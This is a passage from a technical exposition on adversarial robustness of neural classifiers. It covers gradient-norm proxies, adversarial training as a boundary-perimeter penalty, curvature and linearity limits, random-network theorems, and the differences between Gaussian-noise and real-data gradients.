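The formula also explains why the earlier steep ramp moved about twice as much as its gradient norm predicted. A lemma in *Large scale Sobolev inequalities on metric measure spaces and applications* shows that the mean largest change in score is between half and all of the integral of the crossing probabilities. When the budget is tiny, an attacker can raise or lower a score on the ramp by equal amounts, so the largest change is half the range of scores within reach. When the budget is much wider than the ramp, nearly every affected input starts at one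 end and can move only towards the other, so the largest change is the whole range. A jump behaves like an infinitely narrow ramp, but the ordinary gradient does not capture it, as the step function showed.

For a smooth score whose gradient doesn't vanish at the boundary, the flipped share at a small budget is approximately

2ε × (density of scores at 0) × (average ‖∇f(x)‖∗ among inputs with score 0)

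The proxy replaces the last factor with an average over all inputs and drops the density. Multiplying f by 10 makes the gradient 10 times as large, but it also spreads out the scores, so their density at 0 falls to a tenth and the product of gradient and density stays the same.

### Same boundary, different proxies

The following scores all have Gaussian inputs, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.1. The third column divides the average gradient norm by the score's standard deviation, a simple way to remove the effect of scale.

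| Score | Average L2 gradient norm | Norm ÷ standard deviation | Share of inputs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 8.0% |
| 10x₁ | 10 | 1 | 8.0% |
| x₁³ | 3 | 0.77 | 8.0% |
| x₁(2 + sin(100x₂)) | 51 | 24 | 8.0% |
| x₁ − 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| sin(100x₁)/100 | 0.64 | 90 | 100% |

The first four classifiers make identical decisions, because their scores always have the same sign as x₁. The fourth has a far larger gradient norm because its score oscillates rapidly with x₂. The oscillation shrinks to zero as x₁ approaches 0, so the decision boundary stays flat, while the boundaries for other thresholds have many deep folds. By the co-area formula, these folds increase the average gradient norm, but no attacker can use them to change the class.

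The classifier in the last row has the lowest gradient norm and the worst robustness. The absolute value of its score never exceeds 0.01, but the score changes sign every 0.03 units along x₁, so a small perturbation can always change the decision. Dividing the gradient norm by the score's standard deviation reveals that this classifier is not robust. But it doesn't distinguish x₁ from x₁ − 2, and it makes the fourth classifier look 24 times worse than the first.

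For Gaussian inputs, there is also a minimum flipped share that rescaling cannot lower. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Schrott's proof relies on, says that among regions of a given probability, those with flat boundaries have the smallest perimeter. So if a classifier assigns half of inputs to each class, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can flip at least 2Φ(ε) − 1 of them. With a budget of 1, the attacker can flip at least 68% of inputs, even though that budget is less than 2% of a typical input's length when inputs have 3,072 coordinates. The classifier's average gradient norm can still be as close to zero as one likes.

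If the distribution of scores is fixed, the gradient norm also has a lower bound. Schrott proves that the norm is smallest when the score depends on a single direction and never decreases along it. For standard normal scores, the minimum is 1, and only linear scores reach it. The score with the smallest gradient norm therefore also has the most robust boundary, but the fourth row of the table shows that a score can have the most robust boundary with a gradient norm far above the minimum.

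### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

If the loss counts mistakes, one can write the adversarial gap in terms of the boundary alone, without any gradient. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, call the classes 0 and 1 and let A be the region that the classifier assigns to class 1. They prove that

error under attack = clean error + ε × Per_ε(A)

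where ε × Per_ε(A) is the sum of two probabilities:

- that an input belongs to class 0 and lies outside A, but within ε of it;
- that an input belongs to class 1 and lies inside A, but within ε of its edge.

An input the classifier already gets wrong counts as one error with or without an attack, and one it gets right becomes an error only if the boundary is within distance ε. The identity is therefore exact for every budget ε and every way of measuring distance, whether for a finite dataset or a whole population. Bungert and colleagues call Per_ε a nonlocal perimeter because it measures a strip of width ε on each side of the boundary instead of the boundary itself.

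Suppose the sign of x₁ determines the class, but 10% of labels are wrong at random. With an L2 budget of 0.1, an attacker can flip 8.0% of the decisions of the classifier x₁. Before the attack, 90% of those decisions were correct, so the adversarial gap is 7.2 percentage points and the error under attack is 17.2%.

Adversarial training, which fits a classifier to attacked data, amounts to minimising the clean error plus a penalty on the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues use this to prove that an optimal robust classifier exists under mild technical conditions. For L2 attacks, at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary, even if the boundary that minimises clean error is jagged.

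They also identify a setting in which penalising the movement of the score leads to the right decisions. Let the score u(x) lie between 0 and 1, and let the loss be |u(x) − y|. The expected loss under attack then equals the error under attack of the classifier that thresholds u at t, averaged over all t between 0 and 1. This average cannot be lower than the error at the best threshold, so if u is optimal, almost every threshold gives an optimal classifier. The argument requires the score to have a fixed scale, which the limits of 0 and 1 provide, and the choice of threshold to be unimportant, which follows from optimality. Neither condition holds for an arbitrary trained network, whose average error over thresholds may be very different from its error at the threshold it uses.

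*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) studies the limit as the budget ε goes to zero. It assumes that the inputs fill a bounded region and that their density there stays above some positive constant. If the densities of the two classes are continuous, the nonlocal perimeter converges to an ordinary perimeter weighted by the combined density. The adversarial gap is then about ε times the total density along the boundary. This is half the rate at which decisions flip, because half of the flips near the boundary would correct a mistake where the classes overlap smoothly.

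Under a further regularity condition, they prove that adversarial training with ever smaller budgets approaches a classifier with the lowest possible clean error and, among those, the smallest weighted perimeter. When several boundaries are equally accurate, a small amount of adversarial training should therefore favour a short one that runs through regions with little data, regardless of how steep the score is away from the boundary.

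The further condition matters when densities jump. In one of their examples, the input is a single number between −2 and 2, and every threshold from −1 to 1 has the same clean error of 25%. The density of class 0 drops from 3/16 to 2/16 at −1, where class 1 first appears with density 2/16. Under attack, the error is 25% plus 5ε/16 at −1, but only 25% plus 4ε/16 for thresholds between −1 and 1 that are at least ε from both ends. Yet the limiting perimeter, which is 3/16 for the threshold −1 and 4/16 for the others, suggests that adversarial training should choose −1. To get the lower perimeter, one has to move the boundary slightly to the left of −1, and the clean errors this adds outnumber the adversarial errors it prevents. The example therefore can't satisfy the condition in the theorem.

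## How large an attack the linear approximation can describe

The gradient norm predicts the effect of an attack only if the score stays close to its tangent plane for every perturbation within the attack budget, a property called local linearity. Every differentiable score has this property when the budget is small enough. But researchers usually choose the budget so that a viewer wouldn't notice the change, and a budget chosen this way may be too large for the approximation to hold.

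### When curvature outweighs the gradient

For a smooth score, the next term of the expansion gives

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + g·v + ½vᵀHv

where g is the gradient at x and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Under an L2 budget of ε, the gradient term can add at most ε‖g‖₂. If the largest eigenvalue of H is a positive number ν, the curvature term can add at most ½νε². The two limits are equal at

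ε = 2‖g‖₂ / ν

and curvature has the higher limit for larger budgets. The score x₁²/2 has slope |x₁| and curvature 1, so curvature outweighs the gradient wherever |x₁| is below ε/2. With Gaussian inputs and a budget of 0.1, that is only 4% of inputs, which is why the first-order prediction for this score was nearly right.

Curvature can matter at a smaller ε under a max-norm budget than under an L2 budget, because a max-norm budget allows perturbations of L2 length up to ε√d. With 3,072 coordinates, switching from L2 to max-norm at the same ε can raise the upper bound on the gradient term 55-fold and the upper bound on the curvature term 3,072-fold.

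Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, work out how curvature affects the distance to the nearest error. They assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near x. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the class, and let g and ν now describe the loss instead of the score. A perturbation of length r can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖₂r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r shows that the nearest error is at least

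(‖g‖₂/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

away. If c and ‖g‖₂ are both 1, this distance is close to 1 when the curvature is negligible, which is the first-order answer. It falls to 0.5 when ν = 4 and to 0.25 when ν = 24. If the gradient is zero, the first-order distance is infinite, but the bound is only √(2c/ν), or 0.71 for ν = 4.

Their upper bound has the same form, with ‖g‖₂ replaced by the component of g along the direction of greatest curvature. The two bounds coincide if the gradient points in that direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on attacked images. With these cosines, the upper bound in the ν = 4 example is 0.61 and 0.52 respectively, close to the lower bound of 0.5.

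The alignment probably arises because the loss adds curvature of its own. For the logistic loss, the chain rule gives a Hessian of p(1 − p)ggᵀ − ypH, where g and H are again the gradient and Hessian of the score, and p is the probability of the wrong class. If the score is linear, only the first term remains, so the loss curves only along the gradient.

For a ReLU network, the Hessian of the score is zero almost everywhere, and the gradient changes only at the boundaries between linear pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measure how much the gradient changes over a finite step, which captures these changes.

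### Bounding the error directly

The guarantee by Finlay and Oberman described earlier needs no quadratic formula. Its constant, ω(ε), is the largest amount by which the loss rises above its tangent plane within distance ε of any input. For every input and every permitted perturbation,

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ + ω(ε)

Averaging over inputs shows that the adversarial gap is at most ε times the average norm of the loss gradient, plus ω(ε). If the curvature of the loss never exceeds C, then ω(ε) is at most ½Cε².

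They estimated both quantities for CIFAR-10 networks under L2 attacks. Their loss was the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so its negative is the margin. The last column below is the margin, calculated from their figures, that rules out an error for an image with an average gradient norm and an attack budget of 0.5.

| Training | Average gradient norm | ω(0.5) | ω(1) | Sufficient margin |
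|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 1.80 | 3.13 | 3.33 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

For the ordinary network, the error term of 1.80 is larger than the gradient term of 0.5 × 3.05 = 1.53. For the network trained at 8/255, the error term is a tenth of the gradient term. The comparison is slightly unfair to the ordinary network, because ω is a worst case over all images and the approximation may be better at most of them.

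If curvature were the whole explanation, doubling the budget would quadruple ω. ω does quadruple for the network trained at 2/255, but it roughly triples for the one trained at 8/255 and grows by a factor of only 1.7 for the ordinary network. The ordinary network's result suggests that its slope changes sharply within a short distance and the loss then rises at a steadier rate. A quadratic expansion would therefore also describe this network poorly at these budgets.

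The resulting guarantees are useful only for the robust networks. For the network trained at 8/255, the bound guarantees that the nearest error is at least 0.55 away on average, while the best of several attacks needed 0.74. A bound based on the Lipschitz constant gives only 0.18. For the ordinary network, the bound is 0 and the attacks needed 0.12.

Finlay and Oberman also consider an attacker who can choose a perturbation v of any size but incurs a penalty of ‖v‖²/(2δ). To first order, the attacker's best gain after subtracting the penalty is δ‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗²/2. If δC is below 1, curvature of up to C can multiply this gain by at most 1/(1 − δC). This factor is 2 at δC = 0.5, and the argument gives no bound once δC reaches 1.

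### Why a good fit can hide the risk

Squared loss shows how badly the loss gradient can mislead, even when the score is exactly linear. Take a linear model whose residual (its prediction minus the correct value) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. An attacker can increase the size of a residual r by up to c = ε‖w‖∗, which raises the loss by 2c|r| + c². Since the mean of |r| is s√(2/π),

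adversarial gap = 2ε√(2/π)·s‖w‖∗ + ε²‖w‖∗²

for every budget. The first term is ε times the average norm of the loss gradient. The second is the part that the first-order argument leaves out. The table shows both for ‖w‖∗ = 1 and ε = 0.1.

| Residual s | First-order term | Adversarial gap | First-order share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.170 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.0160 | 0.0260 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0116 | 14% |
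| 0.001 | 0.00016 | 0.0102 | 1.6% |

When s falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the average loss gradient becomes ten times smaller, but the gap shrinks by only a little more than half. Fitting the data even better barely reduces the gap, because the second term stays at 0.01. The average norm of the loss gradient therefore understates the risk of a model that fits well. It is reliable only if the largest change an attacker can make to the prediction, ε‖w‖∗, is much smaller than a typical residual. The two terms are equal when ε‖w‖∗ is about 1.6s.

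The score gradient has norm 1 in every row, so it doesn't wrongly suggest that a better fit makes the prediction harder to move. But calculating the gap requires both the residual and the score gradient.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses the same formula, up to a factor of 2 in the definition of the loss, for L2 attacks on linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Dividing the error under attack by the clean error s² gives

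1 + 2√(2/π)·εq + ε²q², where q = ‖w‖₂/s

With s = 0.01 and the other values as before, q is 100 and the attack multiplies the error by 117. Sabelli identifies q as the main quantity determining how adversarial training of these models proceeds.

Logistic loss has a similar problem, but where it starts depends on how far the score can move rather than on how well the model fits. If an attacker can lower the score by c, the first-order term is pc and the second-order term is ½p(1 − p)c². The second-order term overtakes the first-order term when c reaches 2/(1 − p), which is about 2 for a confident and correct prediction.

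### Random networks that are nearly linear

For large networks with random weights, the linear approximation can remain accurate well beyond the nearest change of class. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x))/√k

where ψ is the activation function, each w_j is drawn from N(0, I/d), each a_j is 1 or −1 at random, and the input has length √d. With high probability, the score is at most of order 1, and so is the distance an attacker has to move it. The gradient's L2 norm is also of order 1. A step of roughly constant length along the gradient should therefore change the sign of the score, if the gradient doesn't change much on the way.

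For a smooth activation and at least as many neurons as inputs, the curvature is about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each neuron bends the score only along its own weight vector, and the random signs make most of the bending cancel. By the formula above, the effect of curvature exceeds that of the gradient beyond a distance of about √d, which is the length of the input. With 3,072 inputs, that distance is about 55, whereas the attacker needs a step of length about 1.

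The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off, so the proof depends on how many neurons switch. A step of length 1 in a random direction turns an input of length 55 by about 0.018 radians. The chance that a given neuron switches is this angle divided by π, or 0.6%. Because the neurons have random signs, their effects on the gradient add up like independent errors, and the gradient vector changes by about 11% of its length. This estimate is for a random direction, but the proof must hold for all directions at once, including the one the attacker chooses.

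Later theorems use the same idea. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, sketch it in three steps:

- the score is at most a in absolute value;
- the gradient norm at x is at least C;
- within distance 2a/C of x, the gradient vector changes by at most C/3.

An attacker who moves a distance of 2a/C against the gradient then changes the score at a rate of at least 2C/3 throughout. The total change is at least 4a/3, which is enough to push a positive score below zero. If the score is negative, the attacker moves along the gradient instead. The argument works as long as the gradient keeps most of its size and direction over that distance, even if the score isn't exactly linear.

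*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri) extends the result to deeper networks, and *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removes the upper limit on width.

| Theorem | Activation | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth | two layers | less than exponential in d |
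| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | two layers | from about d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24) |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | any fixed number of layers | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest |
| Montanari and Wu | continuous, with few other conditions | any fixed number of layers | every layer grows with d, without an upper limit |
| Daniely and Mehalel | smooth, in convolutional networks | any fixed number of layers | limited growth from layer to layer |

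In each case, a single gradient step with an L2 length of about ‖x‖/√d changes the sign of the output. For a small colour image, that is about 1.8% of the input's length. Montanari and Wu need slightly longer steps for the probability of success to approach 1, and the convolutional result needs most input values to be well away from zero. Daniely and Mehalel point out that this distance is essentially the shortest possible, since even a random linear classifier requires it.

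Montanari and Wu need less linearity than the others, because they prove only that the score is nearly linear along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the score. They therefore fix the few combinations of weights that determine the gradient and treat the rest as fresh random numbers. The same method covers Gaussian processes, the limit of infinitely wide random networks.

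These theorems describe what happens as networks grow, and real networks can be far from meeting their conditions. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires the narrowest layer, including the input, to be at least as wide as (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the greatest width and C is a constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, the required width exceeds 10²⁰⁰ for a network that takes small colour images. Experiments by Bubeck and colleagues on deeper random networks suggest that the result holds in many more cases than the proof covers.

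Depth also weakens the guarantee. In the theorem for deep ReLU networks, the constant in the attack distance grows exponentially with the number of layers. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some networks whose depth grows like a power of d compute almost the same output for every input, so no small attack can change the output's sign. Montanari and Wu reply that these networks are robust because they give every input the same class. If the network assigned a substantial fraction of inputs to each class, adversarial examples would have to exist, but a single gradient step might not find them, because the score becomes less smooth with depth.

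### Trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity of random networks. Melamed and colleagues, in their work on the MALT attack, give a partial answer for two-layer networks trained on data that lie in a subspace. The weights stay random in directions orthogonal to the data, and the part of the gradient in those directions changes little over distances much shorter than √d. The theorem assumes a smooth, always increasing activation, a wide enough network and data that leave a large share of the dimensions unused. It doesn't cover attacks along directions in which the data vary.

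A simple test of linearity on real networks is to compare an attack that takes one gradient step with one that takes many. If the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points to the worst perturbation and extra steps gain little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 4/255, before and after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on attacked images:

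| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The one-step attack misses many errors in the ordinary network, but in the fine-tuned network the first step causes nearly all the damage. At 100 test images, only a few of the estimated eigenvalues of the loss Hessian were large, and fine-tuning greatly reduced them.

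To test whether lower curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with CURE, a method that penalises changes in the loss gradient over a short step. With a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 had 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD after CURE, 43.7% after adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training. CURE lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 81.2%. Reducing curvature was therefore enough to produce most of the robustness of adversarial training, although such a penalty can also change the gradients and margins.

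This result is compatible with the theorems on random networks, even though those theorems explain adversarial examples by near-linearity. A nearly linear score is vulnerable when its gradient is large relative to its margin, as it is in the random networks. Linearity only determines whether that ratio reliably indicates vulnerability.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens et al., 2019) penalises both the gradient and departures from linearity. For each image, the method searches within the attack budget for the perturbation at which the loss is furthest from its tangent plane. It then adds to the training loss the size of that error and the size of the change in loss that the gradient predicts for the same perturbation. The search takes several gradient steps, but fewer than adversarial training.

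A later method, ELLE, needs no search. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE picks two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them. It compares the loss at the third point with the value interpolated from the other two, and penalises the squared difference. For a quadratic loss, the difference before squaring is proportional to the curvature along the line. ELLE requires three evaluations of the model. But only a few directions have high curvature, so the line between two random points will rarely align with the worst one.

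In robust networks, the gradient can change noticeably within the attack budget along adversarial directions. Melamed and colleagues measured the change in the gradient vector, relative to its original length, for one CIFAR-100 network at budgets up to 8/255 and one ImageNet network at budgets up to 4/255. The change was very small in random directions but larger in adversarial ones. Even so, the linear approximation predicted the scores fairly well along the path to most of the adversarial examples they plotted.

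The average change was nearly the same for both networks, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for the random-network theory, which predicts that the change won't grow with the dimension d. The support is modest, since the two networks also differ in architecture and budget. The theory's main prediction, that the change shrinks as d grows, applies to L2 distances much shorter than √d. A fixed max-norm budget allows distances proportional to √d, so this experiment can't test that prediction.

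For networks without robust training, the most detailed recent measurements show a much shorter linear range. *How Local Is Local Enough?* tests seven image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. It compares the actual change in each encoder's output with the change its gradients predict, for 1,000 ImageNet images and 2,048 random directions per image. The linear range ends when the average size of the change differs from the prediction by more than about 10%, or when the average cosine between the actual and predicted changes falls below 0.9.

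With a tolerance of 10%, the median linear range was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder, where one grey level is 1/255 of the pixel range. For most of the encoders, this is less than the error from rounding pixel values to whole grey levels. With a tolerance of 50%, the medians were still only 0.17 to 1.23 grey levels.

The linear range was shorter still in the direction to which each encoder was most sensitive. The gradients predict a change 130 to 220 times larger in that direction than in a random one, but for at least 90% of images the linear range ended before 0.1 grey levels. Beyond that point, the output moved less than predicted, whereas in random directions it first moved more than predicted and then less. *Neural Expansion* (2026) found the same ordering in small networks trained on MNIST digits, where the approximation held up to a distance of about 0.4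 in sensitive directions and about 1.2 in insensitive ones. Tests in random directions therefore overstate how far an attacker can rely on the gradient.

In residual networks for CIFAR-10, *How Local Is Local Enough?* found that the linear range was inversely proportional to depth before training but nearly the same at every depth afterwards. Theorems about random networks may therefore be misleading about how depth affects linearity in trained ones.

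These encoders produce many numbers rather than one score, and a score built on them could have a longer or shorter linear range. Still, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a close relation between gradient norms and vulnerability at an attack size beyond the linear range of most images in these tests. The approximation can be wrong about the size of every change and still rank networks correctly, as long as it is wrong by a similar factor for each network. That condition is plausible for networks that share an architecture and differ only in the strength of a defence. It is much less safe to assume when comparing an ordinary network with a robust one, because robust training changes the curvature as well as the gradient.

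## Real data instead of Gaussian noise

The lemma behind the proxy holds for any distribution of inputs, but it only relates the average gradient norm to small attacks on inputs from that distribution. An average over samples from N(0, I) therefore only relates to small attacks on Gaussian noise. Applying it to a classifier of photographs assumes that the score's gradients are about as large on photographs as on noise.

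In a high dimension d, standard Gaussian samples concentrate near a sphere of radius √d, because the squared length is a sum of d independent terms with mean 1. With 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image, almost every sample has a length between 53 and 58. Images often have a similar length, since researchers usually rescale them to mean 0 and variance 1, but they differ from Gaussian samples in direction. The 216 directions that account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 contain only 7% of a Gaussian sample's squared length on average, and the chance that they contain even half of it is below 1 in 10²⁹⁰. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that CIFAR-10 images of a single class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions.

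If the density of the data never exceeds K times the Gaussian density, the average gradient norm over the data is at most K times the average over Gaussian noise. But K can be large even in one dimension. For data spread evenly between 2.5 and 3.5, K is about 1,150. For data on a surface with fewer than d dimensions, no finite K exists, so the Gaussian average doesn't limit how steep the score is at the data.

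### Two classifiers in the wrong order

Suppose the input is a single number, with half the data at +3 in the positive class and the other half at −3 in the negative class.

The score tanh(10x) is steep only between the two classes, where it rises from almost −1 to almost 1 within a few tenths of zero. Its gradient averages 0.79 over Gaussian noise but is less than 10⁻²⁴ at the data. The steepness does no harm, because an attacker with a budget of 2 can change the score at the data by only 4 × 10⁻⁹, and no budget below 3 is enough to change a decision.

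Another score equals −3 up to x = 2.95, rises with slope 100 to 7 at x = 3.05, and stays there. It also classifies all the data correctly, with a score of 2 at +3 and −3 at −3. But an attacker can change the class of the input at +3 by lowering it by slightly more than 0.02. A Gaussian sample falls in the steep interval with probability 0.00044, so it contributes only 0.044 to the Gaussian average of the gradient norm.

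| Score | Gaussian average gradient norm | Average at the data | Share of data flipped, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(10x) | 0.79 | practically 0 | 0% |
| Steep window around 3 | 0.044 | 50 | 50% |

The proxy makes the robust classifier look 18 times as vulnerable as the fragile one. Dividing each average by the score's standard deviation under Gaussian inputs reduces this factor to about 7, but the robust classifier still looks more vulnerable. There is also a 64% chance that none of 1,000 Gaussian samples falls in the window, which would make the estimate for the fragile classifier exactly zero. With 3,072 coordinates, no feasible number of samples would include anything like a photograph.

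### Steepness near the data and away from it

Early evidence from real networks comes from Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained a network with 20 layers of 200 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits 128 times and averaged the results. They then moved an input around three kinds of ellipse:

- a random ellipse, whose two axes are standard Gaussian vectors;
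- an ellipse through three training images of different digits;
- an ellipse through three training images of the same digit.

At each point they computed the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities. A point on the random ellipse has the form a·cos t + b·sin t, where a and b are the two Gaussian vectors. Each coordinate has variance cos²t + sin²t = 1, so every such point is a standard Gaussian sample. The random ellipses therefore have the same input distribution as the proxy, although the norm is computed on probabilities instead of scores.

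The norm stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses. Along the other two kinds, it fell sharply near each training image and was lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. Novak and colleagues plot the drop without giving a ratio, but conclude that the norm varies "drastically" with distance from the training data.

Some or all of this drop may come from confidence, which shrinks the gradients of probabilities just as it shrinks those of the loss. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)∇f(x), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. These networks classified all their training images correctly, so they were probably very confident on them. In an appendix, Novak and colleagues assume that score gradients vary little between inputs, and the formulas they derive from this assumption roughly match their measurements on CIFAR-10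 test images.

Their second measure, which doesn't depend on confidence, counts how many neurons switch on or off as the input moves. They found fewer switches near the training images, so the score bends less there, which suggests that the linear approximation holds over longer distances than it does at Gaussian noise. Bending is different from slope, but the two are related. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) proves a bound relating the density of such switches to a network's total variation, the integral of the gradient norm over the input space.

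Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the Jacobian of the scores directly and found much smaller differences. For a ResNet-18, they compared the norms at all ImageNet training images with those at midpoints between pairs of the 1,000 steepest images. The norms were higher at the midpoints, but by less than a factor of 2. In small networks, adding Gaussian noise to the inputs made little difference to the largest norm they found.

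Neither test establishes how well the Gaussian average works for images. A midpoint between two photographs is far more like a photograph than noise is. The noise test used inputs with only 40 coordinates. It also compared maxima, which can agree even when the averages differ.

Khromov and Singh also trained a network on 45 points in a plane, from three overlapping classes. The largest norm at the training points was 136, and a search over a million points covering the whole region found none above 144. The norm was largest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. Novak and colleagues, by contrast, found their networks least sensitive near the training data. The Gaussian average can therefore be too high or too low depending on where the boundary runs, so no fixed factor would correct it.

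A more recent comparison of noise with images measures distances instead of gradients. Salvatore and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and followed the gradient from a starting image until the network was more than 90% confident that the image was a truck. They started from either uniform noise or photographs of other things. Networks that needed a large change from noise also needed a large change from photographs, though the change from photographs was consistently slightly smaller.

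This is some evidence that measurements on noise can rank networks whose robustness differs widely. But the distances are much longer than in an ordinary attack. In the networks with the longest paths, the squared distance from noise to a class averaged about 600, more than the 512 expected between two random noise images. A max-norm attack with a budget of 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3. Agreement over such long distances does not show that the gradients at noise and at photographs agree.

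### Directions that lead away from the data

Even at the data points, good accuracy leaves much of the gradient undetermined. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer than d dimensions, called the data manifold. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem by Anders and colleagues (2020) that for almost any choice of gradients perpendicular to the manifold, provided they form a conservative field, there is a function that has those gradients and is zero everywhere on the manifold. Adding this function to a score changes no output on the data, but it can make the gradient there arbitrarily large.

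For example, if x₂ is 0 for all the data, the scores x₁ and x₁ + 100x₂ agree at every data point but differ wherever x₂ is not 0. Their gradient norms are 1 and about 100, and an attacker who can change x₂ can exploit the difference. *How to track your tangent space* points out that, in practice, the network's limited capacity and the training method restrict the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data.

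What remains of it may come largely from the random starting weights, as in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues on unused dimensions. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) makes a similar argument about the activations inside a network. It found that training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 turned the Jacobian towards the directions in which the activations vary.

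Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, study how much of the gradient points off the manifold. By "off-manifold" they mean perpendicular to the manifold at a data point, so they are not describing distant inputs such as Gaussian noise. Let u be random noise and u_off its perpendicular part. A model is off-manifold robust with factor ρ at x if

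E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

Their first theorem gives the value of this ratio for very weak Gaussian noise. If each coordinate of u has variance σ² and g is the gradient at x, the mean squared change in score is σ²‖g‖₂². The perpendicular noise alone gives σ²‖g_off‖₂², where g_off is the part of g perpendicular to the manifold. The ratio is therefore the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from g_off.

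Srinivas and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the best possible classifier, which knows the exact distribution of each class, has gradients that lie along the manifold and involve only the parts of the input that carry information about the class. To state this, they have to extend the data distribution slightly beyond the manifold, because the data alone don't determine what the best classifier does outside it.

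The experiments on real data used ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods at different strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, provided an estimate of the manifold's directions at each image. The experiments measured how much the class probabilities changed under random perturbations of a fixed size, either along the manifold or off it.

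With little or no robust training, off-manifold perturbations had a larger effect than on-manifold ones. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened the training, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

This test is easier to pass than the definition suggests, because far more directions lie off the manifold than along it. A random perturbation within k dimensions changes the score in proportion to the gradient's length in those dimensions divided by √k. If the manifold has 20 dimensions out of 3,072, random perturbations on and off the manifold have equal effects when the off-manifold part of the gradient is 12 times as long as the on-manifold part. The off-manifold part then makes up 99% of the gradient's squared length, so ρ is still 0.99. A network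 can therefore be less sensitive to random perturbations off the manifold than along it while most of its gradient still points off the manifold.

An attacker can use both the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient, so any average over the data should include both. The Gaussian average may miss changes in either. If the score is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so removing the off-manifold part lowers both averages by the same amount. In a nonlinear network, robust training acts on the score at and near the training images, and the gradient at noise need not change too. Srinivas and colleagues did not measure it there. We also can't tell from a fall in the Gaussian average whether the network has lost sensitivity off the manifold, which reduces accuracy only slightly, or along it, which can reduce accuracy a lot.

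### Theory for inputs that are not Gaussian

Theorists can also study gradients at the data without assuming that the data are Gaussian. Bombari and colleagues analyse their sensitivity measure, ‖z‖₂‖∇f(z)‖₂, at a new test input z from the same distribution as the training data. They assume that inputs have length √d and mean zero, and that the probability that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 differs from its average by more than t is at most 2exp(−ct²), where c does not depend on d. They note that this bound holds for some artificial images produced by neural networks and for simple distributions such as the uniform distribution on a sphere.

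Photographs fit this assumption poorly. The assumption implies that the variance of the inputs in any direction is at most 2/c. Salvatore and colleagues' lower estimate of about 10 dimensions is the squared total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. If the total variance is 3,072, some direction must then have a variance of at least 307, compared with 1 for a standard Gaussian. So c would have to be below 0.007, which makes the guarantee very weak.

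Bombari and colleagues prove opposite results for two models that fit N training labels exactly:

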